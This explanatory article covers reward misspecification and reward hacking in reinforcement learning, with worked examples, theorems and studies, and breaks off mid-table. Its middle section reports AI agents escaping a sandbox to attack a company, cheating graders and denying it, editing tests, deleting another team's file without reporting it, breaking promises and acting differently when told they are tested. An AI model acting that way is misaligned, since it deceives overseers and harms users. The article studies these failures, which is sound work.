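# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning, and whether added guidance can make up for a poor reward

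## What does a reward function do, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number calculated by a rule called the reward function, which the program's designers write by hand or fit to data. They don't have to show the program how to do the task, only provide a way to score its attempts. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots and game-playing programs, and developers of large language models use it to steer them towards answers that people prefer.

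A reward function often represents the task poorly, and the program then learns the wrong behaviour or learns little. Practitioners often respond by adding guidance, meaning any further training signal, such as extra rewards, a teacher's suggested actions, a constraint that keeps the program close to trusted behaviour, or human corrections. How much guidance can help depends on what is wrong with the reward.

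### The learning loop

At each step, the learner, also called an agent, observes the state of its environment. For a robot arm, the state might be its joint angles and the positions of the objects on the table. The learner picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. This repeats until the episode (one attempt at the task) ends. The learner chooses actions using its policy, usually written π, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

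A learner that looked only at the next reward would do badly at most tasks. What it maximises instead is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, discounting keeps the return finite when the interaction could go on for ever, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so a policy's score is its expected return, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

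A reward function gives the designer indirect control over behaviour. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) counts this as a strength because a designer can rate solutions without knowing how to produce one, so a program can become better at the task than any human, as happened with the board game Go in 2016. For the same reason, a learner can also find solutions that score well but that nobody wanted.

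### True and proxy rewards

The true reward is the function that would exactly express the preferences of a system's designers about outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes it as r*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and treats it as unknown to the learner. The learner instead maximises a proxy reward, r̂. Designers may write the proxy themselves, or they may collect people's choices between pairs of behaviours and fit a neural network that predicts those choices. The second method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual one for language models. For many tasks a person can easily write a plausible proxy, but according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is seldom robust to the ways a learner might exploit it.

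*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer made sure that the reward worked in the training scenarios they had in mind, but the learner will eventually encounter others.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The researchers behind eight of them explained how they chose their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove. Only one of the ten publications fully specified its reward function, its discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Each of these details can determine whether a proxy is any good, as a small example shows.

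### One robot, two rewards

Suppose a robot has to lift a block and carry it eight cells to a shelf. Reward A gives +10 on delivery and nothing otherwise. Reward B also gives +10 on delivery, but adds +1 every time the robot lifts the block. This seems like a sensible hint, since the robot must lift the block to deliver it. Delivery ends the episode under both rewards. The discount factor γ is 0.95, and time is counted from the first lift, so a reward at that moment is not discounted.

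Under Reward A, going straight to the shelf gives a return of 10γ⁸ = 6.63 and never delivering gives 0, so the best policy is the one the designers want. Under Reward B, going straight to the shelf gives 1 + 10γ⁸ = 7.63, but the robot can also drop the block and lift it again. Each cycle takes two steps, so repeating it forever gives 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) = 10.26. Delaying delivery by one cycle raises the return from 7.63 to 7.89, and each further cycle raises it again, so the best policy under Reward B never delivers the block.

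Reward B is misaligned because its best policy is not the intended behaviour. Reward A's best policy is the intended behaviour, but the reward is uninformative, meaning that it gives the learner too little feedback to find that policy. If an untrained robot holding the block picks among four moves at random, it will go straight to the shelf about once in 65,536 attempts. It will occasionally get there by a longer route, but nearly every short episode returns zero, and a run of zeros gives the learner no reason to prefer one action to another.

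A rough way to tell the two faults apart is to train the learner longer or improve its search. This helps with Reward A, but with Reward B it brings the learner closer to lifting and dropping forever.

*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a detailed reward with an uninformative one on the task of turning a crystal to a target orientation. The detailed reward scored every move by its direction and size. The other subtracted 1 for every step, regardless of the move. Both gave +100 at the target. The agent learned more slowly with the constant penalty, but by the end of training it performed as well as it did with the detailed reward, evidently because it reached the target by chance often enough to learn from it. An uninformative reward will not work this well on every task. *RDA* (2026), which has a language model write reward functions for simulated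 robots, uses a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else as its lower bound on performance, even though no reward could describe the task more faithfully.

Reward B is faulty because it rewards a means as if it were an end, and even a little of this can do damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The first is a waiting state with zero reward, and a learner that tries to leave it has only a small probability ε of succeeding at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches a stepping stone, where it receives a reward of −1 per step and can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the waiting state. The policy with the highest average reward per step always moves on.

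Suppose the proxy gives a reward of M/20 at the stepping stone. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, staying there yields an average proxy reward of 1 per step. Going on to the goal yields about 0.21, because the learner then spends nearly all its time waiting. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays on the stepping stone, which yields a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the proxy mixes any fixed share of a state's long-run value, however small, into its reward, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to this outcome. The theorem covers only their three states, but many other tasks also have a goal that the learner can reach only rarely and a step towards it that the learner can repeat at will, including the example of the block and the shelf.

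### Separate faults, blurred names

Misalignment and lack of information are separate properties, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They measure a proxy in two ways. Its accuracy is the share of pairs of answers it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Its reward variance is the spread of its scores over the answers the current policy is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so learning stalls as the variance approaches zero, however accurate the proxy is. In a simplified setting, they also construct a perfectly accurate proxy under which the true reward rises more slowly than under a proxy that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

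Reward A fits this description because it puts delivery above everything else but gives nearly all of an untrained robot's attempts the same score. The same reward would be quite informative for a robot that already delivered half the time. Razin and colleagues prove that a proxy that suits one language model can leave another with almost nothing to learn from. Whether a reward is informative therefore depends on the learner as well, whereas Reward B has the wrong best policy for every learner.

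Some writers on reward design treat the properties separately. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lists invariance (a redesigned reward should keep the original best policies) and informativeness (it should speed up learning) as distinct requirements. Roy likewise says that a reward must allow efficient learning and lead to the intended behaviour, but that these aims often conflict. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) gives a reason for the conflict. A single reward at the end is often an easy way to state a goal accurately, but it is hard to learn from. A reward that gives feedback along the way is harder to get right. Designers unhappy with Reward A are likely to write something like Reward B.

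A reward can also be both uninformative and misaligned. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) deliberately simplified the rewards for a set of simulated robot tasks, and they give the example of a reward only for picking up the object. Such a reward gives feedback only rarely, so it is uninformative even when picking up the object is the whole task. When the robot must also put the object somewhere, the reward is misaligned too, because nothing in it favours finishing the task.

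Moroncelli and colleagues call both sparse rewards and imperfectly shaped ones "suboptimal". Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, treats signals that are "sparse, delayed, or poorly aligned" as a single cause of poor learning. The term "misspecified" is no more precise. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) applies it to nine proxies that differ from the true reward, for example in how they weight each aim, and separately records whether training on each proxy made the true reward fall. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's order of preference.

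That last definition is stricter than misalignment. If Reward B gave 14 for delivery instead of 10, going straight to the shelf would be worth 10.29, slightly more than the 10.26 for lifting forever, so the best policy under the reward would be the right one. But a robot that dawdles and delivers after ten steps would get only 9.38, less than one that lifts forever and never delivers, so the reward would still rank these two policies in the wrong order.

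The loose vocabulary causes much of the confusion over whether guidance works. If a method works well with sparse rewards and its inventors report that it overcomes "suboptimal" or "misspecified" ones, readers will take the result as evidence about rewards like B, which the experiments may never have tested.

### What it means to override the learner

The learner's own objective is the expected return under the reward that its designers gave it:

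J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

A reward function describes what training pushes a policy towards, without establishing what goals the policy comes to represent internally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats those goals as a separate problem from providing a well-specified reward.

Guidance may override the learner by acting in its place. Moroncelli and colleagues describe two versions. In one, an expert's policy mixes with the learner's, π = (1 − β)π_learner + βπ_expert, so that β sets how often the expert intervenes. In the other, a guide controls the robot for the first h steps and the learner takes over afterwards. As long as a competent expert is in control, the block reaches the shelf whatever the reward. But the guidance doesn't change J. With Reward A this is no drawback, because a few guided trips let the robot experience the +10, and it can then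 learn to deliver the block by maximizing J. With Reward B, lifting and dropping the block still scores higher than delivering it once the expert stops intervening. A robot that never happened to drop the block might keep delivering it, but only because it hadn't tried the alternative.

Guidance overrides the learner in a different sense when it adds a term to what the learner maximises and so changes which policy is best. Some methods that train a robot from a teacher add a penalty equal to the squared distance between the learner's action and the teacher's. Extra rewards can also change which policy is best, sometimes for the worse. Murphy imagines a football player that earns a bonus for touching the ball and so learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Reward B likewise adds a well-meant extra to Reward A.

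The change can also be for the better. A penalty of 0.3 each time the robot drops the block short of the shelf reduces the return from lifting forever under Reward B from 10.26 to 7.33, below the 7.63 for going straight to the shelf. The best policy is then the one the designers wanted. If they reduce the penalty to zero during training, as they would with transient guidance, the return from lifting forever goes back to 10.26.

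## What happens when a learner optimises a reward that points to the wrong behaviour?

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program that behaved much like the imaginary robot that lifts and drops its block forever. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. The program played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for getting round it. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

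We can't tell from the boat example alone how often a plausible reward goes wrong like this, or whether a more capable learner would do better or worse.

### Nine proxies for four tasks

For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), three researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained learners on them and scored the resulting behaviour using the true reward.

In the traffic task, the learner controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID task, it decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep the social-distancing rules for a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. In the last task, the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

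The researchers sorted the proxies by their type of error. A proxy with the wrong weights includes everything the designers want but gives some goals too much or too little importance relative to others. A proxy with the wrong concept replaces one measure with another that seems to mean the same thing, such as high average speed in place of short journeys. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing in too few places. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

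| Task | Proxy | Error | Did the true reward fall as the network grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too lightly | Weights | No |
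| COVID | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too lightly | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting, not points | Concept | No |
| Glucose | Minimises medical risk, not the patient's costs | Concept | Yes, but not suddenly |

The main experiment varied the size of the learner's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. This happened with one of the four proxies that had the wrong weights and three of the four that had the wrong concept. Nine cases are too few to establish that the wrong concept is more harmful, but it is plausible, because a proxy with the wrong weights still penalises every kind of harm at least a little.

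### Stopping the merge

With four of the proxies, once the network passed a certain size, the proxy reward rose quickly and the true reward dropped sharply because the learner had switched to a different way of doing the task. The researchers call this sudden change a phase transition.

In one example, a car has to join a highway. The designers want short journeys, so they use the average speed of all the cars as a proxy reward. A small network learns to merge the car into the traffic, which slows the other cars slightly. A large network stops the car before it merges and keeps it there. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumber it and no longer have to slow down, so the average speed rises even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

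An invented example shows how average speed, the proxy, can rise while the average journey takes longer. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is waiting to join, and each has 3 km to travel. If the car merges, all 21 drive at 20 metres per second and take 150 seconds. If it stays put, the other 20 drive at 25 metres per second and take 120 seconds. The average speed is then 500/21 = 23.8 metres per second, so blocking the merge scores higher on the proxy. The stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, but its journey time keeps growing. Once it has waited 750 seconds, the average journey time reaches 150 seconds, the same as if it had merged, and any further waiting makes the average longer.

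The small networks scored well on the true reward only because they hadn't found the behaviour that the proxy rewards most. A designer who tested a small network and liked the result would have had little warning of how the larger one would behave.

When the proxy reward in the COVID task left out political cost, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But it also imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which the true reward penalised as a political cost.

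The glucose result is more debatable. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers assumed $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall. This counts as a failure only because the researchers took the view of a patient who has to keep costs down. A patient with good insurance might consider the same treatment a success.

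### Longer training, finer control, better information

A bigger network doesn't always make a more capable learner, so the researchers also tried other ways of strengthening it. They trained for longer on Riverraid with the proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly. The true reward first rose with the proxy, then fell as training continued. This proxy had done no harm when only network size varied, so a "No" in the table doesn't mean the proxy is safe.

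In the traffic task, the learner's chosen acceleration was rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed value. Smaller values gave the learner finer control, and the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. In the COVID task, more random testing gave the learner better information about the epidemic, and the true reward tended to fall slightly, with no clear change in the proxy reward. These two results are weaker evidence of reward hacking because the proxy reward rose little or not at all as the true reward fell.

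In one Riverraid case, rewarding the wrong concept did no harm. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points. However, some learners exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level, which let them collect the survival reward without playing.

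Checking whether a proxy correlates with the true reward may not reveal that the proxy is a bad one. The researchers measured this correlation over 30 episodes, once very early in training and again when the learner had reached its highest proxy reward. It was usually positive, even for some proxies that led to reward hacking, and it was lower but still high after training. Only the average-speed proxy at the merge had a negative correlation. Theorists have worked out conditions under which a correlated proxy is safe to optimise, but a correlation measured early in training is weak evidence about behaviour the learner has yet to discover.

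Automatic warnings weren't reliable either. The researchers tested detectors that compared each learner's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network and treated large differences as a sign of trouble. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 89% on a traffic bottleneck but only 45% on the COVID task.

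### Language models that cheat

According to NIST, the US standards institute, developers of language models began to encounter reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. The reward often comes from a grader, an automatic process that scores the model's output, for instance by running tests on its code. It can be easier for the model to raise its score by changing the tests than by fixing the code.

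Cheating of this kind has already done harm outside the test environment. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

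Other tests have produced much lower rates. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates the work. The models' rates of cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. Such figures depend on the tasks and on how the testers detect cheating. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in coding tasks, so that a program can detect when a model uses one.

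By late 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheated on at least one broad test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal lists further scores from the same test: 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

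The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but the top and bottom of the list differ by far more than that.

Newer models don't behave better on every test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers an earlier version of the model with the lowest score on Gray Swan's test. AISI asked it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, with its cyber safeguards off and another language model simulating the environment. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

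### Working for the grader

A model that rarely cheats might be doing what its users and developers want. It might instead be doing whatever it expects the grader to reward, and avoiding cheating because it expects the grader to penalise it. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, because a model can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader internally. The boat in the lagoon, for example, needed no concept of a score.

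The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour followed. They did this by training the model further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise this as a test and respond accordingly. One copy of the model trained on documents describing a grader that prefers list comprehensions and users who prefer for-loops, which are two ways of building a list in the programming language Python. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe what each party wants but never how an AI behaves, so the model can't just imitate them.

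Both parties have to appear, with opposite preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties shared it. A model that wrote more comprehensions might then have been trying to please its users. With opposite preferences, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, users want the alternative) − R(users want f, grader wants the alternative)

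where R is the share of the model's solutions that contain the feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To combine results from different features and tasks, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, which keeps a feature that is already very common or very rare from hiding an effect.

They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its role less thoroughly than the others.

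Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from the reinforcement learning run that produced OpenAI's o3. This run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the other sets.

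They also replaced coding style with honesty. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. After training on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents instead said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. The rates for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, which suggests that it already acted as if only finishing the task would count. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

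Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to favour the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks until they learned to edit the files containing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version with this training. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had evidently learned something broader than how to edit them.

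The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from checkpoints without the safety training that a released model would get. Training on invented documents may also have unintended effects on a model, but these would not easily explain why the late checkpoints responded much more strongly than the early ones. The researchers examined several other explanations, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and found none that accounted for the change.

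### Does less cheating mean less score-seeking?

Højmark and colleagues note that in June 2026 the evaluator METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in one of its standard set-ups. Five months later, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in about one run in a hundred on Gray Swan's test. The two tests differ too much to measure a trend. If the improvement is real, it could be because models no longer pursue the score or because they have learned which kinds of cheating lose points.

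A small experiment with Anthropic's models gives some reason to suspect the second. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a planted loophole and added a line at the start of the prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

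On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The automatic graders were right about the Fable 5.2 runs they marked as cheating, although the model's descriptions of its solutions made the graders look mistaken when peralice first skimmed the runs. The numbers in those descriptions differed from the ones in the model's code. On a separate programming task with a flawed scoring system, the model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured. The investigation took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

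Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series, internally represents environments that are easy to hack differently from those that are hard to hack. Højmark and colleagues cite this result and also note that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model had been using information about the grader to earn reward, including when its written reasoning didn't mention a grader.

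Still, some of the improvement is probably real. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. Users also benefit when an agent leaves another team's files alone, whatever the reason. But a reward-seeking model would also cheat less if its graders got better at catching it, so low cheating rates don't show whether models have stopped pursuing the score. Repeating the invented-documents experiment on GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 would be a more direct test, though Højmark and colleagues warn that the method may fail on models capable enough to recognise an implanted belief.

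Penalising each cheat that developers find may teach a reward-seeking model only what the grader checks. The model would then have no reason to behave well where nobody is checking.

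## When is an imperfect reward still safe to optimise?

When designers can't write down the true reward, a proxy that leaves things out is still harmless if it never rewards a change for the worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that such proxies almost never exist when the learner can choose any policy, including policies that pick actions at random.

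### Policies as points on a map

The proof starts from a simple way to calculate a return. For each state s and action a, work out how often a policy takes that action in that state, discounting later visits just as the return discounts later rewards:

F(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Together these discounted counts make up the policy's occupancy measure. The expected reward at step t is the sum of R(s, a) P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) over all states and actions, so adding up the discounted steps gives

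J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

The return is therefore linear in the counts, with each count multiplied by its reward. Reward B gives 1 for a lift and 10 for a delivery. If the robot carries its block straight to the shelf, it makes 1 lift and 0.663 discounted deliveries, for a return of 7.63. If it lifts and drops the block forever, it makes 10.26 discounted lifts and no deliveries, for a higher return of 10.26.

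Each policy can be plotted as a point, with lifts on the horizontal axis and deliveries on the vertical axis. Under any given reward, policies with equal returns lie on a straight line. Suppose a learner starts at a point in the middle of the plot, and two lines pass through that point, one joining policies with the same true return and the other joining policies with the same proxy return. If the lines differ, they divide the plot into four wedges. In two of the wedges, both returns are higher than at the starting point or both are lower. In the other two, one return is higher and the other lower. A learner that moves into the wedge with higher proxy return and lower true return has hacked the proxy.

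These wedges disappear only if the two lines coincide, and then the rewards rank either every pair of policies the same way or every pair in opposite ways. The same argument holds with more states and actions, where the map has more dimensions and the lines become flat sheets.

### What the theorem says

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they put the policies in the same order. They prove that if the set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it are equivalent on it.

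An open set here means a policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. This guarantees that the learner can step from the point into any of the wedges. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, policies that depend only on the current state, and rewards that depend only on the current step, but it doesn't restrict how actions change the state.

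In the block example, raising the delivery reward to 14 made delivery the best policy but left some of the other policies in the wrong order. The theorem implies that any bonus for lifting, however small, also leaves some policies in the wrong order.

The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies whose return is within some small amount of the best, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Both sets contain open sets, which is all the theorem requires.

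### A finite list of policies

The result changes if the learner has only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and whose owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is safe, as long as the robot must either clean a room or leave it. Switching from one set of rooms to another then never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is unsafe, because a clean attic scores higher on it than a clean bedroom and kitchen.

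The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can randomise its actions. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem as first published for finite policy sets in general. In the corrected version, if the policies' occupancy measures don't all lie on one straight line, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. One can be found by gradually turning the true reward towards its opposite. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so the reward at the first tie is unhackable. If all the occupancy measures lie on one line, every pair ties at the same moment and the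 proxy is trivial. The original version required only two policies with different occupancy measures, but with just two policies, a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or tie them.

The theorem's guarantee is of limited practical use. The proxy may differ from the true reward only by a single tie between policies, and learners usually assign probabilities to their actions, so the result for infinite policy sets applies to them. In one environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that any reward that tied three of the four deterministic policies also tied the fourth.

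A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The definition counts any disagreement over how policies rank, however small, even if the learner would never come across those policies. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would give no credit for doing so. Four of the nine proxies in the previous section did no harm as the networks grew. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* quotes a looser definition, which applies to proxies correlated with the true reward and counts hacking only when the proxy's best policy does worse than a reference policy.

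### Why the true reward rises before it falls

An imperfect reward that ranks two policies in the wrong order does damage only if training moves the learner from the better policy to the worse one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies the sequence of policies that training passes through. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

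The possible occupancy measures form a region with flat sides and corners. The corners are deterministic policies, and an untrained learner that picks actions at random starts inside the region. Training on a proxy roughly follows the path of steepest ascent, which moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then follows that side.

In a simple example, a walker in a walled field gets a proxy reward for going north, but the designers want it to go 60° east of north. The walker heads due north, gaining half a metre in the intended direction for every metre walked, until it reaches a wall running north-west. If it follows the wall, it still gains 0.71 metres of north per metre walked but loses 0.26 metres in the intended direction, so the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. If the wall had run only 20° west of north, following it would have gained 0.17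 metres per metre in the intended direction.

Karwowski and colleagues measure how far a proxy is from the true reward by the angle between them, after removing the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking of policies. Steepest ascent on the proxy follows a series of straight stretches through the region of achievable state-action visit frequencies. If the angle is less than 90° and the path starts inside this region, the first stretch always raises the true reward, but later ones may not. Each stretch gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before, and the risk of losing true reward grows as that rate falls.

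This gives a rule for stopping early. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. For the walker, whose proxy has length 1, the threshold is sin 60° = 0.87. The walker should stop on reaching the north-west wall, where moving along the wall gains only 0.71 per unit, but can safely continue along the wall at 20°, where it gains 0.94.

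The rule guards against a loss under every true reward within the angle θ, even though continuing would have given a better result under most of them. If the designers had wanted the walker to go 60° west of north, following the north-west wall would have worked very well, but the rule would still have forbidden it.

The researchers tested this on grid worlds, branching trees and randomly generated environments. They drew two rewards at random, treated one as true and blended them in different proportions to make proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. The falls were milder when the learners gave less weight to future rewards. Because people don't write rewards at random, the percentage can't be used to estimate how often a designer's proxy will fail. The experiments do show that the pattern can occur without an unusual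 environment.

Stopping early prevented the fall in every case, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. A bigger problem is that designers need to know an upper limit on the angle, which depends on the true reward they were unable to write down. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expensive expert judgements. An estimate that is too high only makes training stop sooner than necessary, but one that is too low removes the guarantee.

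### How the learner changes the harm

The angle between two rewards does not depend on what the learner already tends to do. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that these tendencies can determine whether an error in the reward does harm. They analyse policy gradient, the usual method for training language models by reinforcement learning.

Their learner receives a single prompt and chooses one output from a fixed list. Each output y has a score called its logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: a higher logit means a higher probability, and the probabilities always add up to 1. In the simplest case, the outputs have no features in common, so training on one doesn't directly change the logit of another. The logit of y then grows at the rate

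p(y) × (r(y) − V)

where p(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward under the current policy. The difference r(y) − V is called the advantage. A likely output that is slightly better than average can therefore grow faster than an unlikely one that is much better.

Suppose a policy initially produces three outputs with probabilities 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45. If their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, the average true reward at the start is 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.

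| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Logit growth under the true reward | Logit growth if the mediocre output scores −1 |
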